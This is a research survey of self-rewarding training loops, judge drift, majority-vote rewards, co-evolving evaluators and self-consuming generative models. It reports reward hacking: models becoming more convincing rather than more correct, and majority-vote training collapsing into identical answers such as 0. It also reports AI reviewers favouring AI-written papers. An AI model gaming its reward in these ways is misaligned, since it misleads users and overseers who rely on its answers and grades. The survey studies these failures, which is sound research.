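Meta-rewarding kept improving the model in the fourth round, when ordinary self-rewarding had almost stopped doing so, but it is less clear that better judging was the reason. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had labelled, the original model agreed with GPT-4 56% of the time and the final meta-rewarded model 57%, a difference well within the margin of error. When each model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with the final models from both methods 64% of the time.

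The judge also became more lenient. After one round of training, the meta-judge preferred the grading with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. Two rounds of judge training raised the average grade for answers from the original model from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, although those answers had not improved. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained the model only as a writer. With most grades near the maximum, the judge had little room to separate good answers from better ones.

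### Chosen and rejected answers become alike

The training signal can also fade because the answers converge. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B and used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the training pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine.

DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the two answers are nearly identical, the two changes to the model's parameters nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference between the two gradients is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers. As that distance approaches zero, training stalls, regardless of the answers' quality.

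They describe this as collapse, but their benchmark results look more like saturation. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 11.0% after the first round to 15.7%, 17.1% and 19.7%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the score peaked at 9.4% in the third round and then fell to 8.8%, a drop within the margin of error.

Their remedy uses the original model's worst answer as the rejected one whenever it scores lower than the current model's worst. It also trains a temporary next version of the model and uses that version's best answer as the chosen one if it scores higher. Two rounds of this took about as much compute as four ordinary rounds and gave a win rate of 29.4%. The first change alone reached 29.1% after four rounds, so most of the benefit came from taking rejected answers from the original model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the remedy's win rate was 33.7%, compared with 32.9% for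 ordinary self-rewarding.

This anchor preserves the contrast within each pair, but the current model still judges which answer is better. When Wang and colleagues used a separate 13-billion-parameter judge instead, both methods performed better.

### Higher self-scores without higher accuracy

Arithmetic problems have known solutions, so they can distinguish better answers from more persuasive ones, which open-ended benchmarks can't easily do. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and used the known solutions only to audit the loop. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

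A more lenient judge could produce the same figures, so Zhou also had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after the first round. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. The judge was the same both times, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. The share accepted also rose from 44% to 55% with a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

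In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solution and left the rest of the training unchanged. Acceptance no longer outpaced accuracy, which suggests that self-grading had caused the gap. Accuracy still rose by only three points, so the model could learn little in this setup even with perfect labels.

To expose the problem, Zhou made the model answer in a format that suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can grow larger when the writer is less accurate. When the model could reason normally, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

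When the judge worked out its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted 1% of wrong answers, down from 72%. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the handicapped writer had got wrong, so it usually had a correct answer to compare with. The benefit should be smaller on problems that the judge can't solve either.

*J-Zero* (2026) applies a similar principle to training the judge. Its judge evolves together with a solver that answers tasks and a challenger that invents them, but the judge's training pairs must be labeled independently of its own signals. Wang and colleagues go further in their survey of reward hacking, arguing that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

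### Majority vote as the reward

For problems with short final answers, a model can grade itself without writing any verdicts. It solves each problem many times and treats the most common final answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 solutions per problem. When the model trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with true labels. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached with true labels, and then collapsed.

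As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. The collapsed model produced almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Identical answers always win the vote, so this policy earns the maximum reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. It also derived the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel and again answered 0.

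#### Why the vote reinforces itself

Suppose that, on a single problem, each round fully optimizes the policy against the latest vote, with a KL penalty of strength τ towards the previous policy. Each round then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/τ). Take a model that initially gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 25%. With τ = 1, the wrong answer's share rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls to 4%.

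He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar result. Both results hold whether or not the initial majority answer is right.

Other self-generated rewards work similarly. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, uses the logarithm of the model's own probability for an answer as its reward. If the previous policy is also the reference, the best next policy raises every probability to the power 1 + 1/τ and rescales. With τ = 1, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4. This helps if the more likely answer is usually the better one.

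He et al. tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, including majority vote and several measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell in nearly all settings, and even the most stable of them collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text.

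#### Why training helps at first

The single-problem account can't explain the early gains. If training only strengthened existing majorities, a model would never learn to solve a problem whose majority answer was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each update combines many problems and changes parameters they all share. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

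Across five models, the average update from majority vote pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within the margin of error. The direction also held when 20% of the true labels were deliberately made wrong at random. When the 20% were instead made wrong by a shared rule based on answer length, the cosine between the updates from corrupted and true labels fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When the rule made 31% wrong, the cosine was negative.

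In 20 steps, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training with true labels raised it to 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would. Wilson and colleagues studied only these early steps, while the collapses above came hundreds of steps later. A policy that answers 0 to everything makes the same error on nearly every problem, which is when, according to their argument, training should fail.

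Stability also depends on the size of the training set. He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Accuracy on other tests improved even when the majority answers to almost all of the 32 problems were wrong. With so few problems, small changes to the model are enough to make its solutions to each one agree, after which the reward provides almost no further signal. In a large set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its solutions disagree, and it can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

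### A loop with 4,096 possible outputs

In a language model, it is hard to tell whether a loop stalled because the judge drifted or because the policy stopped exploring. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, built a loop small enough to measure both exactly. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible outputs, each with a fixed true quality. The policy and the judge are separate small neural networks, and the judge is initially trained so that its scores partly agree with true quality.

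Sarr could therefore calculate the policy's average quality without sampling. Judge alignment is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality across all outputs, where 1 means that both rank the outputs in the same order.

| Condition | Mean true quality | Judge alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge updated after every policy update (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
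| Average score of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Slower updates with a small labelled correction | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Judge continually corrected with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

In the baseline, quality rose in the first iteration and then barely changed. By the third iteration, the policy produced almost the same output every time. The judge's alignment fell, but the scores it gave the policy kept rising. The last row of the table shows that much better outputs were available, but that condition relies on knowing the true quality, which a real developer doesn't.

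This is one researcher's blog experiment, which used five random seeds and did not involve language. Sarr reports only the best of several settings for each remedy, including the best of three update speeds. One baseline seed settled at a much lower quality than the rest, which pulls down the baseline mean. Averaging several judges removed that bad result without improving the quality the other seeds reached, so perhaps half of the apparent gain from slower updates (0.16 of 0.32) comes from avoiding one bad run.

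### Why freezing the judge helped little

Freezing the judge prevented drift and kept alignment at 0.72, but quality was almost the same as in the baseline. The frozen judge's errors remained, and the policy could still exploit them, as policies do with other fixed reward models. If scores and quality followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.72, an output scoring three standard deviations above average would have an expected true quality only about 2.2 standard deviations above average. Zhou's unchanged judge also accepted more wrong answers after the writer was trained.

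Slower judge updates are not always better. Quality was 1.59 with constant updates, 1.91 with one update per ten, and 1.61 with a frozen judge. Sarr suggests that the policy needs a judge that adapts, but slowly enough to leave time for exploration. Better alignment can't explain the gain over the frozen judge, because the slowly updated judge was slightly less aligned. Occasional changes in the scores may simply have moved the policy away from outputs it would otherwise have settled on. The periodic resets fit that idea, since they gave better quality than the frozen judge at the same alignment.

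The evidence from majority-vote training is also mixed. Shafayat and colleagues computed the votes once, from the original model, and trained against those fixed labels. Training was much more stable than with constantly updated votes and performed about as well. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that true labels would give. Fixed labels may therefore prevent runaway feedback but slow progress, though the two studies used different models and measured different things.

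In GANs, by contrast, a faster evaluator can stabilize training, because the discriminator learns from real data at every update. Sarr's baseline judge is updated without real data, and frequent updates mostly fit it to the policy's shrinking range of outputs. The best practical condition in the experiment combined slower updates with true labels for a small random sample of outputs. Sarr calls this a toy version of meta-rewarding, but a meta-judge has no true labels, so the result is stronger evidence for using outside labels than for having a model evaluate its own judgments.

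## The Red Queen Gödel Machine: evaluators replaced only after an outside test

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) combines infrequent evaluator updates with outside labels, as Sarr did in a much smaller experiment. The system searches simultaneously for agents that write code, papers or proofs and for agents that grade this work. A new grader replaces the current one only if it scores better on labels from outside the loop.

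The search changes the agents' code and prompts but not the underlying language model, which is GPT-5.5 in the main experiments. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's original theoretical proposal, a Gödel machine is a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so later systems test each change instead. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 hypothesis that species have to keep adapting just to keep up with competitors that also adapt.

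### One epoch of the search

The system keeps an archive of versions arranged as a family tree. Each version is a shared codebase for several agents, such as a writer and a reviewer, plus a meta-agent that can edit all of the code, including its own. At each step, the system either adds an edited copy of some version to the tree or tests an existing version on one task and records success or failure.

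A version's score pools its own results with those of its descendants, because an edit that doesn't help immediately may lead to later ones that do. If a version succeeds 4 times out of 10 and its descendants 26 times out of 30, its score is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The system spends most of its effort on high-scoring branches and occasionally tries others. This search method comes from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system with a fixed evaluator.

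Iacob and colleagues divide the search into epochs:

1. The system freezes the current evaluator.
2. It searches for better task agents, using the frozen evaluator to accept or reject their work.
3. The same search also produces new evaluators. The system tests these challengers on held-out labels: conference decisions for paper reviewers, human grades for proof graders, and accepted or rejected code changes for code reviewers.
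4. At a checkpoint, the candidate with the best score on those labels becomes the evaluator for the next epoch. Ties go to the incumbent.
5. If the evaluator has changed, the system erases every result that depended on the old one. It keeps results that came from running code or from the held-out labels.

The score in step 4 is a cautious estimate of accuracy. If a candidate has judged S examples correctly and F incorrectly, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. The true accuracy exceeds this score with 95% probability if every accuracy was equally likely beforehand. More evidence raises the score even if accuracy stays the same, so a candidate with 8 correct judgments out of 10 scores 0.53, while one with 80 out of 100 scores 0.73. A challenger with 9 out of 10 scores 0.64, so it can't displace an incumbent with 80 out of 100.

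### Why the system erases old scores

Saved versions and the evaluator do not change within an epoch, so each version has a fixed chance of success on each task. More tests give a better estimate of that chance, as they would if the evaluator never changed. The theory of the earlier search method therefore applies within each epoch. However, that theory assumes perfect knowledge of how productive each branch of the tree will be, which the real search can only estimate.

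Keeping old scores would mix two standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 80 of a writer's 100 papers and its stricter replacement accepts 2 of the next 10. The stricter reviewer also accepts 5 of 10 papers from a newer writer. The first writer ranks higher if the old results are kept, because its pooled acceptance rate is about 75%. Erasing them lowers that rate to 20%, so the newer writer ranks higher at 50%.

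In a control run without erasure, the rankings of versions before and after an evaluator replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator barely affected the search. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. Some of that reordering could be noise, since erasure leaves less evidence about each version. In another run without erasure, the system switched from one reviewer to a second, switched back, and eventually stopped making replacements.

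Erasure means the new evaluator has to score old work again. The system limits this re-scoring by letting the evaluator change only at checkpoints placed at powers of two (after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on). Most of the experiments used a budget of 12,288 evaluations. With that budget, re-scoring everything at every checkpoint would take about 16,000 evaluations, compared with a worst case of about 75 million if the evaluator could change after every evaluation.

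### How much worse an evaluator can get

The outside test is noisy, so a worse evaluator can win by luck. Iacob and colleagues bound how much worse it can be. Suppose every candidate's score is within η of its true accuracy on the kind of example in the test. The winner scores at least as high as the incumbent, but its score may be η too high and the incumbent's η too low, so its true accuracy is at most 2η below the incumbent's. If η is 0.03, an evaluator with 84% accuracy could lose to one with 78% accuracy, but not to a less accurate one.

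The bound is loose when there are few labels. In the earlier example, 80 correct judgments out of 100 gave a score of 0.73, seven points below the observed accuracy. An η of 0.07 would allow a fall of 14 points.

The task agents have no similar protection. There is no bound on the number of replacements or on the total value of the erased evidence, and no proof that the search converges to the best pair of agent and evaluator. The family tree also remains after each replacement, including branches that grew because an earlier evaluator scored them highly.

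The choice of evaluator depends only on the outside labels, which the task agents can't change. In the two-variable loop described earlier, this would put b, the evaluator's response to the generator, close to zero. Some influence remains because the agents share code and the search favours versions that do well in every role. But much of the system's stability probably comes from keeping b small.

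Iacob and colleagues acknowledge in a blog post that the fixed labels providing this protection also limit the evaluator to what those labels can measure.

### Results on code

Polyglot is a benchmark of programming tasks that come with tests, so a learned evaluator isn't strictly necessary. The researchers added a code reviewer because its verdicts take much less compute than having an agent complete and test a task. The best coder passed 119 of 166 held-out tasks (71.7%), compared with 116 (69.9%) for the same search method with fixed evaluation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

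The search also used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens (the units of text that the models read and wrote) before first finding its best agent. But both searches continued to the same budget, and a developer would not know when that agent appeared that it was safe to stop.

On DeepSWE, a harder coding benchmark designed to prevent models from relying on memorized solutions, the scores were 82.1% and 75.0%. The held-out set has only 28 tasks, so the scores differ by two tasks (23 and 21).

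Even that difference is hard to attribute to better evaluation. The system replaced the DeepSWE reviewer 11 times, and most of the reviewers accepted nearly every patch (a proposed code change), whether or not it passed the tests. Only the last one distinguished good patches from bad. On patches that it and an earlier reviewer both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones and 47% of the passing ones, while its predecessors accepted 85% and 89%.

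The last reviewer also scored highest on the outside labels, so in this case the outside test picked a reviewer that was better at judging the agents' own work. But the search had found its best coder after only three replacements, when the reviewer was still accepting almost everything.

Shared code is a more plausible source of any benefit. Of the 52 accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected shared code or both roles. One edit in the best coder's ancestry added an instruction to treat a review as a hypothesis that could be wrong when revising work. The coder may therefore have benefited from consulting a reviewer, even though that reviewer's scores were nearly useless for selection. On Polyglot, 90% of accepted edits changed shared code.

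### Results on proofs

The proof grader compares each proof with a reference solution. On 100 held-out proofs with human grades, the grader from the new search was more accurate than any grader from the fixed-evaluator search, and the system found it using a third as many tokens.

Two edits produced the final grader. The first added instructions to be conservative and penalize unproved steps. The second added instructions to accept compressed proofs and briefly cited standard results, which brought the grader closer to the human grades. The blog post describes an evaluation that gets harder as the agents improve, but this replacement was more lenient than the grader before it. The successive Polyglot reviewers also had narrower grounds for rejecting code. The outside labels can make the standard either stricter or more lenient.

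The better grader did not clearly produce a better prover. Three graders, including the new search's own, gave scores out of 7 to each prover's solutions to 20 olympiad problems.

| Prover | All three graders | Without the search's own grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-built pipeline | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| Fixed-evaluator search | 3.73 | 3.60 |
| New search, best prover | 4.33 | 4.03 |

Without that grader, the lead over the hand-built pipeline disappears. A lead over the fixed-evaluator search remains, but it is about the size of the standard error, and the new search used four times as many tokens to find this prover. An earlier prover, found with less than twice the baseline's tokens, scored the same as the baseline.

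### Reviewers that favoured AI-written papers

In the paper-reviewing task, the outside labels were conference decisions on human-written papers, so they didn't cover the generator's outputs. The fixed-evaluator search selected one reviewer for agreeing with these decisions. It matched them on 88 of 100 held-out papers and accepted 45% of those papers. But it accepted between 64% and 86% of papers from the AI writers, or 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written papers. The fixed reward model in the Cooper experiments had the same weakness.

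Iacob and colleagues corrected this at an epoch boundary. They collected the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. A candidate's score combined its accuracy on human papers that conferences had accepted, on human papers that they had rejected, and on this adversarial pool. A reviewer that rejected everything would score perfectly on the last two groups but fail on the first.

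The corrected reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of papers from the writers that had evolved alongside it. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%. It is instructed to require a clear contribution and supported claims, and not to be swayed by fluent writing. That wording had appeared early in the search, before the adversarial pool existed, so the pool selected a stricter reviewer that the search had already found.

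The pool also restores the feedback from generator to evaluator, because the writers' papers now help determine which reviewer wins. The system rebuilds the pool after each replacement, so scores from different epochs don't measure the same thing. A reviewer can win while becoming less accurate on human papers, and the 2η bound on the combined score doesn't prevent this.

Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the AI-written papers are about as good as the human ones. Nobody checked this, and every paper in the pool counted as one that should be rejected, regardless of its quality.

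### A writer judged by four AI reviewers

The largest reported gain is in paper writing. Four AI reviewers each judged 100 papers from every writer. On average, they accepted 21.8% of papers by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% by the best writer from the new search. Finding that best writer took about five times as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search. With nearly the same number of tokens, the new search had already reached 38.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on searching longer.

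The table compares these rates with each reviewer's acceptance of human papers.

| Reviewer | Human papers | Baseline writer | New writer, similar cost | New writer, five times the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed prompt from Sakana AI | 13% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| HyperAgents (an earlier self-improving system) | 25% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer selected only for accuracy | 45% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
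| Corrected reviewer | 32% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 29% | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

Every reviewer preferred both new writers to the baseline. The corrected reviewer is part of the same search as the new writers, but there is still an increase from 26% to 44% without it. The writers therefore learned more than how to satisfy one reviewer.

The four reviewers and the writers all run on GPT-5.5. The reviewers differ only in their instructions, so they may share the model's blind spots, including any preference for its own style. On average, they accepted the best writer's papers considerably more often than human conference submissions. Either the writer outperformed many researchers, or the reviewers were still too lenient.

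The second explanation is more likely. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, and they began the search with no tools for running experiments. A reviewer who sees only the finished text can judge whether the results look convincing, but not whether anyone obtained them. Adding judges built on other models would help only partly, since Zhou's mixed panel was also fooled more often after self-rewarding training. Having human experts check the claims would be a much better test, but no human graded the papers or the proofs.

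The baseline was also weak. Its writer had evolved against the Sakana prompt, which accepted 1% of the writer's final papers, so the search could hardly distinguish better writers from worse ones. In a separate run with a different model and a frozen learned reviewer, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers, which also left no basis for selecting among writers. Replacing the reviewer can restore a useful signal in either case, but a well-chosen fixed reviewer might have given the baseline writer much of the same benefit.

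### Frozen examples as a check on drift

A changing evaluator makes rising scores hard to interpret. *DecoEvo*, which also evolves task agents and grading criteria together, warns that if a system chooses new criteria by the current agent's score, scores can rise because the test got easier. A labeled outside test avoids this, but many tasks have no labels.

SceneGen, which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *ELMES+*, uses a check that needs fewer resources. It writes grading criteria for teaching tasks, such as explaining a poem to a third-grader, and revises them together with the test questions and answers. After the first round, it freezes a few question-and-answer pairs and scores them again under each later set of criteria. The frozen answers can't improve, so a change in their average score must come from the criteria or from noise in the judge. SceneGen issues a warning if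 the average changes by more than a set amount.

The frozen answers have no correct scores, so the check can detect that the standard has changed but not whether it has improved. Fixing a criterion that was too lenient would set off the same warning as loosening a good one. An average can also hide opposite changes. If one answer's score rises from 2 to 4 and another's falls from 4 to 2, their ranking reverses but the average stays the same.

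SceneGen compares each round only with the one before, so it can miss gradual drift. With a threshold of 0.3, the average could rise by 0.25 in each of four rounds, a full point on a five-point scale, without triggering a warning. Comparing every round with the first would catch this. SceneGen also returns to its highest-scoring version when scores fall, which could favour a lenient set of criteria. Liu and colleagues don't report testing how well the drift check works.

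Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Grader?*, use a small number of labels instead. They fit an evolving metric to ten reference items, then audit it on a separate labelled set not used in the fitting. The separate set matters because ten items are very few. Under the cautious score used in the Red Queen system, even an evaluator that judged all ten correctly would get only 0.76.

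## Models retrained on outputs that users select, while users' tastes change

In the Red Queen system, outside labels decide when the evaluator changes, but nothing plays that role when the evaluators are a model's own users. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four versions of an image and lets them pick one to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged images. A model trained on it therefore learns from what users liked about an earlier model, and by the time it is trained, users may have come to like what the earlier model showed them.

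### Selection with fixed tastes

Ferbach and colleagues start with users whose tastes don't change. In each round, the model produces K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is the reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry rule from two candidates to K. The next model is trained to reproduce the distribution of picks, without using any scores or rejected candidates.

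If K is very large, the next model is

p_next(x) ∝ p(x) × e^r(x).

After t rounds, each output's probability is proportional to its initial probability times e^(t·r(x)). RLHF would produce the same policy with a KL penalty of strength 1/t towards the initial model. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening this penalty, even though nobody set out to optimize a reward.

If two outputs are equally common at first and their rewards differ by 1, the better one's share rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds when users choose among very many candidates. With two candidates per choice, it rises to 62%, 72% and 82%, because both candidates are often the same output, which leaves users no choice.

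Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's reward, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r. The average therefore keeps rising until all remaining outputs have the same reward. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-reward outputs among those it could produce at the start. If several outputs share the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

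Mixing real data into every training set prevents this collapse. In the two-output example, if half the training data are real and evenly split, the better output's share settles at about 67%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the real data. Real data therefore preserve variety by limiting how far the model can move towards what users prefer.

### When taste follows the model

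Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let taste change as well. They describe each output x by a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, such as an image classifier's ratings for each class. Users share a taste vector w of length at most 1, and the reward is the dot product w·φ(x). A user shown K candidates picks x_k with probability

e^(τ·w·φ(x_k)) / (the sum of the same expression over all K candidates).

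Here τ is the sharpness of choice, not the strength of a KL penalty. If one candidate's reward is higher by 1, users are 2.7 times as likely to pick it at τ = 1 and 148 times as likely at τ = 5. The model and taste then change as follows:

p_next = (1 − η) × reference data + η × users' picks
w_next = (1 − β) × w + β × average features of p_next

The synthetic share η is the fraction of training data made up of model outputs that users selected, and β is how fast users' tastes move towards what the model shows them.

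With fixed taste and no real data, the model always converges to the output that users prefer. If taste changes, the result can depend on whether the model or taste changes faster. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, with unrelated features. The model produces A only 10% of the time, but taste gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4. Let τ = 1 and the number of candidates be very large. If taste changes slowly (β = 0.01), A becomes more common than B in round 15, and the model converges to A. If taste changes quickly (β = 0.5), the weights shift to 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B after users see mostly B for one round, and the model converges to B.

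### Without real data, any output can become the endpoint

If the model produces only one output, users can select nothing else, so retraining returns the same model. Users' tastes shift to match that output's features and then stop changing. Every possible output therefore has its own equilibrium, including outputs that users disliked at the start.

Mixtures can also be equilibria if users like everything in the mixture equally. For example, a model could produce ten classes of image equally often for users who favour none of them. This equilibrium is unstable because if one class gains a slight lead, users see more of it, come to like it more and pick it more often.

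Wei and colleagues prove that a single-output equilibrium is stable if no other output has the same features. If another output did, users couldn't tell the two apart, and selection wouldn't remove a small share of the second. They call the result "winner lock-in" and describe the winner as having an initial advantage, but their theorem requires a very large one. With ten fully distinct classes, the winner must already make up more than 87.5% of the outputs, and taste must be within a distance of 0.25 of the winner's features, so the theorem covers only the end of a takeover.

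Lock-in also depends on the assumption that people come to like what they see. If exposure instead pushed taste away from the model's average features, the even mixture of ten classes would be stable without any real data. With τ = 5, β = 0.01 and very many candidates, small deviations from that mixture would spiral inward, shrinking by about 0.5% per round. The two-variable loop has the same difference between raters who come to like a style and raters who tire of it.

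### The proven condition for a single endpoint

Real data can remove the dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and taste converge to the same equilibrium from every start if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1.

The constant L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how much users' picks change when the model changes, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) bounds how much those picks change when taste changes. As in performative prediction, the proof shows that loops with different starting points get closer every round. Here they get closer because they share reference data, so only the small synthetic part of their training data can differ. The speed at which taste changes, β, affects how quickly the loops converge but doesn't appear in the condition for convergence.

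At τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the condition allows a synthetic share of at most 0.28%. At τ = 5, the value used in the main experiments, it allows about one synthetic example in ten billion.

A more careful estimate allows much more synthetic data. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that K, the number of candidates, can replace L_p. If two models differ in 1% of their outputs, users who see four candidates from each will face different choices at most 4% of the time. A similar argument reduces L_w to τ/2. The condition then becomes η < 1/(K + τ), which for two candidates allows 33% synthetic data at τ = 1 and 14% at τ = 5. The main experiments assume an unlimited number of candidates, for which this condition gives no guarantee.

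### Airplanes and cats

The experiments use the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are divided equally among ten classes. In each round, an image model generates 10,000 candidates, and a simulated user population selects 5,000 images from them. The model then trains for 1,000 steps on a set of 5,000 images, which may include real photographs as well as selected ones. The simulation uses the equations above to choose images and update the users' taste, with image features from a classifier.

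When users initially preferred only airplanes and training used no real data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When users initially preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. The table shows how the airplane result changed with the share of synthetic data in training. The last column gives the range of airplane shares that the training data allow, whatever users pick, if the model reproduces its training mix.

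| Synthetic share | Airplanes in the experiment | Range allowed by the training mix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Over 95% | 0–100% |
| 50% | About 50% | 5–55% |
| 20% | Below 50% | 8–28% |
| 10% | Close to an even share | 9–19% |

With 90% real data, the classes stayed in nearly equal proportions whether users initially preferred airplanes or cats. At τ = 5, the 10% synthetic share is about a billion times what the theorem allows, so the proof does not cover the stability observed here.

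However, the experiment is a weak test of the theorem's conclusion. With 90% evenly mixed real data, each class must make up between 9% and 19% of the training mix, which nearly guarantees an even result. With β = 0.01, taste also moves only about 18% of the way towards the model's average in 20 rounds. The two populations therefore still had very different tastes at the end, although under the theorem tastes should eventually converge too.

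Solving the equations for ten fully distinct classes, with τ = 5 and very many candidates, shows that the even mixture is stable as long as the synthetic share is below 67%. But above about 43%, there are also stable equilibria in which one class leads. At 50%, the leading class makes up about half of the outputs, as airplanes did in the experiment, and which class leads depends on users' initial tastes. Using half real data therefore limits how far one class can lead but doesn't eliminate lock-in.

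The equations predict the experiment's speed much less accurately. At τ = 5 without real data, they predict that airplanes will reach 94% after one round, but the experiment took 20 rounds to reach that share. At τ = 1, they predict over 90% within five rounds, but in the experiment the classes were still nearly balanced after 20 rounds. Incomplete retraining could explain part of this gap, since 1,000 training steps may move the model only part of the way towards the selected images. If so, the experiment at τ = 1 may have ended before lock-in became visible.

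Airplanes took over more slowly when users chose between only two candidates. The same happened at β = 0.3, because users' taste at first moved towards the model's even mixture and selection became less one-sided. Their taste returned to airplanes as airplanes became more common.

Wei and colleagues found similar lock-in with two other models. In an older type of diffusion model, the share of airplanes reached 58% to 59% after ten rounds in each of three runs. With GPT-2, a small language model trained on news stories, over 90% of the stories produced after ten rounds were about sports when users initially preferred sports.

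### Choosing the real data

Developers who can choose which real data to add can protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output each, at the lowest cost. They assumed that an airplane or automobile photograph costs 1 unit and a frog photograph 30, with the other classes in between. Their method tries different shares of synthetic data and finds the cheapest suitable reference data for each share.

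| Reference data | Synthetic share | Cost per round | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met the target for about a third less than the even mix that also met it. The comparison doesn't include an even mix with a synthetic share between 20% and 50%, which might have met the target for less than 65,600.

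The method gives each protected class about 8% of the training set even if users never pick it, because each class makes up 24.3% of the reference data and the reference data make up a third of the training set. This minimum doesn't depend on the loop having a single endpoint, which has been proven only for a range of synthetic shares that is far from the 67% used here. The designed mix contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes have no guaranteed share.

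The guarantee requires the model to reproduce the proportions in its training data, but GPT-2 didn't. Even when trained only on an equal mix of news topics, it produced uneven outputs. To compensate, the reference data were designed for 40% world news when the target was 15%. World news still reached only 14%, although 90% of the training data were real.

### Users who disagree

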